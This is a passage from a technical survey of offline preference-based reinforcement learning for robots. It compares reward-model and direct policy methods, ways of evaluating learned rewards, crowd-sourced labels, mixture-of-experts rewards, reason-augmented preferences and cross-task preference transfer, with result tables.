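(The main results give 762.9 instead of 794.5 for the walker.) The representation beat every earlier method even with a fitted reward. For the cheetah and the walker, it contributed more to the improvement than the switch to direct search. DPPO and OPPO, which have no reward model, did worse on all three bodies than OPRL, which has one. This is probably in part because they imitate recorded behaviour, and exploratory recordings contain few good runs. OPRL also had the advantage of choosing its own comparisons.

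The representation method achieved returns of 920 for walking forward and 983 for walking backward using the same cheetah recordings, so data bias can't explain its scores. In a separate test on the quadruped, cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

The method needs recordings with good coverage. A simulated point robot almost never reached a goal in the bottom right corner, which the recordings rarely cover. With human labels for the pen task, the method scored 70.2 on a small set of human demonstrations, while DPPO scored 76.3. On a second pen dataset, the method scored 89.0 and DPPO scored 75.1.

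### From ten labels to thousands

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced VOTP, provides the clearest test with very few labels. It compares IPL, CPL, DPPO and the plain pairwise baseline using the same ten labelled pairs. Each score is an average over four datasets, and the last column shows IQL with a reward of zero at every step.

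| Tasks | IPL | CPL | DPPO | Plain pairwise baseline | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 46.4 | 26.8 | 58.7 | 65.3 | 50.4 |
| Meta-World | 42.4 | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 51.4 |

The paper concludes that explicit reward models are more robust when labels are scarce. The locomotion averages support this, but on Meta-World all three direct methods beat the baseline. None of the four methods performed as well there as training with a reward of zero, so the Meta-World results mostly show which method's performance drops least when there are too few labels.

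The locomotion result also depends on the type of dataset. DPPO beat the baseline on both medium-replay datasets, averaging 47.3 to the baseline's 34.5. The baseline's overall lead comes entirely from the medium-expert datasets, one of which (walker2d) doesn't require a useful reward.

CPL was at a particular disadvantage in this test. For all but one dataset, the labels came from a script that compared summed rewards, which violates CPL's assumption about how people judge. The ten pairs also covered only 20 segments, far fewer than the thousands used in CPL's own Meta-World tests.

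With more labels, the direct methods are competitive but not clearly better. In their own papers' locomotion tests, CPL beat its nearest reward-model baseline by about 5 points and OPPO beat its own by about 4. IPL scored about 4 points below its baseline on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Hejna and Sadigh gained 16 points on the same eight datasets, more than any of these gaps, by tuning the ordinary reward network and cropping its training segments. Yang and colleagues' larger gains suggest that making better use of the unlabelled archive matters more than whether the method has a separate reward network.

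### What an explicit reward model is still useful for

Researchers can check a reward model for errors, such as the baseline's high rewards for a failed attempt to lift the banana, before they run a robot. With CPL, they can see which actions the policy makes more likely, but not whether a bad action comes from an error about the goal or about how to reach it. IPL and the representation method are easier to inspect than CPL because researchers can calculate the rewards they imply.

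An accurate reward model can also remain useful when the environment changes. Suppose a robot has learned to reach a room through a door that someone later locks. A reward for being in the room is still correct, so an offline algorithm could use it to learn another route from recordings of that route. A policy trained by CPL would keep heading for the locked door, because CPL trains the policy on the advantage of each action, which depends on which routes are open.

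A reward model can also score every step of new recordings without further human labels, and any offline algorithm can then use the scored data. DPPO's classifier can compare new segments, but it doesn't provide the per-step rewards that most offline algorithms need. Binary reward labelling can't use new recordings until someone compares them.

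## Do learned rewards hold up with real annotators and in new situations?

A reward model is worth reusing on new recordings only if it scores them accurately. Most results so far come from scripted teachers and from behaviour in the same archive that supplied the labels. Human annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another, and a new task or robot brings situations that no label covers. Researchers have to measure a reward model's quality to find out how much these differences matter, and the three usual measures often give conflicting results.

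### Accuracy, correlation and return

Held-out accuracy is the share of labelled pairs, set aside before training, that the reward model ranks correctly. Measuring it doesn't require a simulator or a true reward, but the result depends heavily on the test pairs. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs compare a running robot with a fallen one, and the other ten compare two good runs. A reward model that only detects falls ranks the 90 correctly and gets about half of the other ten right by guessing, so its accuracy is about 95%. It still can't help a policy improve from a decent run to a good one. Accuracy also ignores the size of errors, so a reward model can have high accuracy and still badly overrate a single step.

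Correlation with the true reward takes size into account, but it can be low even when the learned and true rewards favour the same behaviour. Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor and has to reach position 3. The true reward is 3 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. A learned reward gives 1 for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step away. Without discounting, every route from the start to the goal earns a total of 3 under both rewards, but their correlation across the five possible steps is only 0.41.

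The two rewards differ by what researchers call shaping, an extra reward of the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a "potential" to each state. In the corridor, the potential is 0, 1 and 2 at the first three positions and 0 at the goal, so the extra rewards cancel over a whole route. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. As *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) explains, EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form that shaping doesn't affect, rescales it, and measures the remaining difference over a chosen set of transitions. In the tests of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, this distance predicted the return of policies trained on a learned reward, even in environments the reward learner had not seen.

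Like correlation, EPIC requires a true reward, and its result depends on the chosen transitions. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes neither measure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a potential of −100 everywhere adds exactly 1 to each reward, so the constant counts as shaping under EPIC. Neither measure would therefore detect the badly chosen constant that can make a hopper prefer to fall.

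The trained policy's return is the measure closest to what users care about, but it may not reveal a bad reward with some offline algorithms. Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward on halfcheetah-medium-replay with a constant, which gives no information about which behavior is better. The return fell only from 4,138 to 3,935 with AWR, but from 5,603 to 1,145 with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL).

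On their traffic-merging task, accuracy and policy scores gave exactly opposite rankings of five ways to choose comparisons:

| Choice of comparisons | Held-out accuracy (%) | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1 | 110.1 |
| Information gain, seven networks | 86.1 | 92.1 |
| Disagreement, seven networks | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Disagreement, one network with dropout | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| Information gain, one network with dropout | 89.3 | 84.2 |

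Each score averages only three runs, and the accuracies are close together, so some of this may be chance. In the small maze, the least accurate reward model led to the worst policy, but the most accurate one led to only the third best.

Larger comparisons also conflict on whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that reward models with markedly different accuracy at predicting preferences led to similar policies across 12 D4RL tasks. This may be because many D4RL datasets produce a good policy with almost any reward. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models to capture how strong each preference is, generally found that more accurate reward models also produced better policies. Its tests covered three simulated bodies and a highway-merging task, with 4,000 scripted comparisons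 for training. Accuracy is probably a better guide to policy quality when the task requires a good reward and the test pairs resemble the choices the policy will face.

### Labels from a crowd

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected labels from about 100 paid workers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. The labels cover 30 tasks, and both LEASE and Pang and colleagues' work on diffusion-based rewards used them.

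The workers received written instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs that experts had labelled, discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold, and revised the instructions when they noticed common problems. To test these measures, experts labelled 300 segments of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Five workers then labelled 100 each under three conditions. Accuracy rose when the workers saw the examples and rose again when the researchers also discarded work below the threshold, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

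Agreement is this high partly because the instructions specify much of what counts as better. Under the walker instructions, a robot about to fall is worse than one walking normally, even if it has travelled further. If both walk steadily, the one that travels further is better. The 98% agreement is therefore evidence that workers can apply the researchers' criteria consistently on one task, not that people agree on what good driving or walking looks like.

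These rules also differ from those of a scripted teacher, which can't take an imminent fall into account. The table compares policies trained on the two kinds of labels. Its averages are recalculated from the results for individual datasets because a few of the printed averages are slightly off.

| Tasks | Offline algorithm | True reward | Per-step, scripted | Per-step, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
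|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 81.6 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| Locomotion | TD3+BC | 76.1 | 74.9 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Simulated hand | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

With IQL, rewards learned from crowd labels do about as well as those learned from scripted labels, and on AntMaze both come close to the true reward. With TD3+BC, scripted labels work far better for the per-step network, but crowd labels work better for the transformer. Each result averages three runs, and some results vary greatly between runs.

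Reward models are also hard to rank by return because the order can change with the offline RL algorithm. On hopper-medium-replay with crowd labels, the per-step network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7 with IQL, but with CQL they scored 1.8 and 53.0.

Learned rewards sometimes appear to beat the true reward because the run with the true reward failed. On the simulated hand, CQL averaged 40.2 with the crowd's per-step rewards and only 2.1 with the true ones. On one pen dataset, CQL scored −1.4 with the true reward while IQL scored 128.1 with it, so the true reward can't be the cause of CQL's low score.

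In each of five Atari games, 2,000 crowd labels led to a higher average score than 2,000 scripted labels. The difference was clear only in Breakout (33.5 compared with 3.0) and Q*bert (11,302 compared with 8,171). The crowd workers had been asked to play each game for at least ten minutes before labelling. They may have recognised good positions before any points were scored, which a script comparing points would miss.

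The driving tasks are closer to the cases where people want learned rewards. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward with eight components, including 20 points for reaching the goal and −40 for a collision, and revised it several times. Policies trained on it succeeded in 70% of tests, compared with 71% for crowd labels and 63% for scripted labels based on the same reward. On the left turn, crowd labels did best, with a 70% success rate compared to 53% for the written reward. In one example, the car trained on the written reward hit a vehicle waiting at the junction, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped behind it.

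But the driving recordings were fairly good. For each task, 800 runs came from an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, and 200 came from one that succeeded at least 95% of the time. Imitating these runs might give similar success rates, and the results don't include a constant reward as a control.

Yuan and colleagues also found some evidence that active selection can work with human labels, which Shin and colleagues did not. They started with 20 random pairs and then twice chose 40 pairs on which the reward networks disagreed. Choosing pairs in batches meant that workers did not have to wait after every answer. This method scored 64.4 on a medium AntMaze dataset and 63.3 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 47.0 and 42.8 for 100 random pairs.

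Where no true reward exists, people can judge the final behaviour. In another test, workers compared clips of a simulated walker on separate qualities, such as speed, stride and how humanlike it looked. Users can set a target level for each quality in the resulting policy. Five evaluators watched three clips, each made with a different level of humanlikeness. All five correctly identified the most humanlike clip, and four identified the least humanlike. Three clips are a small sample, but the evaluators judged the intended quality directly.

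### Several experts for inconsistent labels

Even with shared instructions, one worker may care more about speed and another about balance, and the same worker may change criteria over time. *PrefMoE* replaces the single reward network with a mixture of four. A transformer first processes the states and actions of a segment separately. Four "experts" then combine the two streams in different ways, and each predicts a reward $\hat r_t^k$ for every step. A further network looks at the whole segment and assigns each expert a weight $g_k$, with weights that add up to 1:

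$$\hat r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^k.$$

If the experts' weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and they score a step 1, 0, 0.5 and −1, the step's reward is 0.65. A small penalty keeps the average weights close to equal. Without it, training soon relied on a single expert.

The weights depend on the segment, not on who labelled it. If half the annotators prefer a fast, unsteady run and half prefer a slow, steady one, the best prediction for that pair is 50%, whether the model has one expert or four. The mixture can help when different criteria matter for different kinds of segments. To represent people who judge the same segment by different criteria, it would need data on which person gave each label.

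The locomotion and AntMaze tests used Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels, and the Meta-World tests used labels from ten annotators. All policies were trained with IQL. RIME filters out labels it classifies as likely to be wrong. The last column gives the plain baseline's scores from Yuan and colleagues' paper, which also used IQL and the same crowd labels.

| Tasks | Plain pairwise baseline | RIME | One expert | Four experts | Plain baseline, Yuan and colleagues |
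|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (six datasets) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| AntMaze (two datasets) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| Meta-World (five tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 | not tested |

The printed locomotion average for four experts is 84.3, but the individual scores average 83.5. In the paper's own tests, the mixture beats the plain baseline by 23 points on locomotion and 29 on AntMaze. Against Yuan and colleagues' run of that baseline, it leads by only two points on locomotion and trails on AntMaze. *PrefMoE* says the baseline scores poorly on AntMaze because it can't use history, but a per-step network scored 49.9 on the large maze in the earlier paper, above the mixture's 44.8, so the training set-up is a likelier explanation.

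The comparison between one expert and four is more trustworthy because everything else stays the same. Four experts scored about six points higher on both locomotion and AntMaze. Another experiment suggests that the extra parameters don't explain this gain. It used the same number of labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. With 10 annotators, one expert and four scored almost the same. As the pool grew, the score with four experts stayed nearly level while the score with one fell, leaving a wide gap at 100. The small gain on Meta-World, which had only ten annotators, fits this pattern.

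The mixture also performed fairly well despite random errors. For each additional 10% of labels flipped, its locomotion score fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for one expert and 2.5 for RIME. With 30% flipped, it kept 88% of its original score. Choi and colleagues' ranked lists also tolerated random flips. *PrefMoE* reports only policy scores, so it does not directly test its claim of more robust preference prediction.

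### What counts as a new situation?

Researchers use "generalisation" for several different things:

- *Unseen segments.* The reward model scores clips that nobody labelled, from the same dataset as the labelled ones.
- *New combinations.* The policy joins recorded steps into behaviour that no recording contains in full.
- *New tasks.* The goal changes, and nobody labels behaviour for the new goal.
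- *New bodies or visual conditions.* The goal may stay the same, but the robot or the appearance of the scene changes.

Held-out accuracy on an archive tests whether a learned reward generalizes to unseen segments. The crowd-label and PrefMoE policy results also test this, because the learned reward scores the rest of the dataset. Success on unseen segments doesn't imply success in other kinds of new situations. For example, a reward for running fast may rank every unseen halfcheetah clip correctly but be meaningless for a robot arm.

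Shin and colleagues used behaviours in the open arena and with the cart and pole to test new combinations. They taught the point robot to circle the arena, trace the shapes of a "2" and a "Z", and stay near the top. In a maze, 25 comparisons were enough to make it take a longer route to the goal around a forbidden region.

In these tests, the reward model mostly scored states like those in the recorded data. The random recordings of the cart and pole already contained some balancing, and the policy balanced the pole more by finding actions that led back to those states. The result supports combining learned rewards with stitching, but it does not show that the reward would be right for states unlike those in the data.

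The six-person study adds evidence that reward learning works with different annotators. In the fixed-goal maze, every policy trained on one person's labels scored between 114 and 124, whether the labels were chosen at random or by disagreement between networks. A constant reward scored 30.5 in the earlier benchmark test, so the labels clearly conveyed the goal. However, all participants were teaching the same simple task, so the study provides little evidence about people who want different things.

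### Giving reasons for preferences

The reward model learns from labels that record which segment the annotator preferred but not why. Suppose an annotator always prefers clips in which a robot picks up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box is always red. A reward for picking up red boxes fits these labels perfectly but will be wrong when the larger box is blue.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* adds a short written reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, represents a segment as a list of numbers $\phi$ and uses a fixed language model to turn the task description and the reason into lists $\theta$ and $\psi$. The total reward of the segment is $\phi^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

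$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into a reason-related part $\phi_{\parallel}^\top\theta$ and a remainder $\phi_{\perp}^\top\theta$. Training requires the reason-related part to explain the preference. A strict version of the method also pushes the remainders of the two segments to be equal. A looser version only encourages the segments to differ more in the reason-related part than in the remainder.

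Suppose the preferred segment gets 2 from the reason-related part and 1 from the remainder, while the rejected one gets 1 and 3. The preferred segment then totals 3 and the rejected one 4, so the predicted preference is wrong. Ordinary training could correct this by raising the reward for anything the preferred segment contains, including the colour red. The strict version has to increase the difference between the reason-related rewards of 2 and 1 and shrink the difference between the remainders of 1 and 3.

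In the first tests, the larger cube was always red in some training tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. The second set of tests used three Meta-World tasks for training: pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. The new task was to pick up and place the puck without a wall. The table shows reward accuracy (%). The cube results come from reward models trained on two tasks. "Reasons as extra labels" trains the plain model to predict the reason-related preference as well, without splitting the reward.

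| Test | Plain model | Reasons as extra labels | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the larger cube, same colours | 95.3 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 96.7 |
| Pick the larger cube, colours swapped | 60.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| From camera images, same colours | 87.0 | 84.7 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| From camera images, colours swapped | 16.7 | 29.0 | 70.7 | 43.3 |
| Three Meta-World training tasks | 78.1 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
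| New Meta-World task | 54.7 | 55.3 | 66.3 | 62.7 |

A reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail when conditions change. With camera images, the plain model ranked 87% of pairs correctly with the original colours but only 17% with the colours swapped, far below chance, because it had learned to rely on colour. More labels with the same flaw did little to help. In the version without images, going from 200 to 2,000 labels per task raised accuracy after the swap from 57% to 69% for the plain model and from 73% to 91% for strict ReCouPLe.

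Varying the irrelevant feature also helps. When training covered four tasks instead of two, the plain image model's accuracy after the swap rose from 17% to 53%, and strict ReCouPLe's rose from 71% to 96%. Unlike VOTP's test with moving backgrounds, these tests change the reward model's input.

On the new Meta-World task, ranking 66% of pairs correctly is a real improvement over 55%, but about one pair in three is still wrong. The plain model ranked only 58% of pairs correctly on the most closely related training task (placing the puck beyond a wall), despite 2,000 labels, so its failure on the new task is not purely a failure to transfer.

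The researchers then used each reward model to score recordings of the new task and trained an offline policy on them. Both versions of ReCouPLe led to more successful policies than the other methods, with up to twice their success rate. Across the reward models, accuracy on new situations correlated with policy success at 0.92, much more strongly than in the traffic-merging test. However, this correlation is based on only four reward models, which differed widely in accuracy. The method saves labeling, but training the policy still requires recordings of the new task.

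A program, rather than a person, wrote the reasons. It looked up the components of Meta-World's reward, such as grip and progress towards the goal, and selected one at random, favouring those on which the preferred segment had the larger lead. If the leads on two components were 2 and 1, it would choose the first 73% of the time. It then attached a prewritten sentence for that component. Such a reason reveals part of the formula used to produce the label. People's reasons may be vaguer, or may leave out what decided their preference.

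Two further tests on the cubes suggest that annotators may not need to give a reason for every pair or word their reasons in the same way. Strict ReCouPLe still reached 78% after the colour swap when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, and it reached 87% with 16 different phrasings of each reason.

### Transferring preferences without new labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, transfer preferences between tasks and between robots, without written reasons or labels for the new task. They usually used two or three source tasks and collected 100 human labels for each. The idea is that people want some of the same things in many tasks, such as a direct approach to the object and a steady grip.

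The method has an offline stage and an online stage. Offline, it trains three components on the source labels. The first is an encoder that turns segments from different tasks into codes of the same length. Each task has its own input layer, so robots with different joints can share the rest of the encoder. The second is a network that compresses the difference between two segments' codes, because a preference compares two segments. The third is a reward model that takes the shared codes as input.

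During online training, a policy starts practising the new task in a simulator. The method forms pairs from the policy's behaviour and labels them by optimal transport, as VOTP does. It compares the pattern of distances among the source pairs with the pattern among the new pairs, rather than comparing videos. A weighted vote of the matching source pairs then determines each new pair's label.

The method gives doubtful labels less weight. If 70% of the vote favours the first segment, the pair gets that label with a weight of 0.7. To reduce the influence of pairs unlike those in the source tasks, the method multiplies this weight by $e^{-D/\bar D}$, where $D$ is the error when the second network compresses and reconstructs the new pair, and $\bar D$ is the average error on source pairs. In this example, the final weight is about 0.26 if the pair's error equals the average and about 0.09 if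 it is twice the average.

On manipulation and walking tasks, policies trained this way learned about as well as policies trained with labels or rewards for the target task, and sometimes better. They also outperformed policies trained on labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, or on labels transferred by an earlier method, PEARL. When the source and target tasks used different simulated arms, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points, while the other transfer methods did much worse. PEARL was at a disadvantage because it assumes that both robots have the same number of state and action variables, so Wang and colleagues had to pad its inputs with zeros.

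They also ran two of the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm. The arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and picked up and placed an object in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. Because the rewards were used only during training in simulation, these trials test whether the policies, not the rewards, transfer to a real robot.

The approach improves the new policy by trial and error, so it needs a simulator or a robot that can practise safely. In principle, it could work offline from a fixed archive of the new task, but the experiments don't test this. Without practice, the archive would also have to include the pairs that reveal the reward model's errors.

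Transfer is also limited to preferences that appear in the source tasks. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the learned preference direction corresponded most closely to progress towards the object, less to a direct path, and least to smooth motion. Closing drawers, for example, may never reveal what matters to someone who wants a robot to carry a full cup without spilling. When the researchers removed the safeguards against unfamiliar pairs, performance suffered most on stacking cubes and walking, whose decisive movements the source tasks barely covered. The safeguards can give a bad guess less weight, but they can't supply a preference that is missing from the source tasks.
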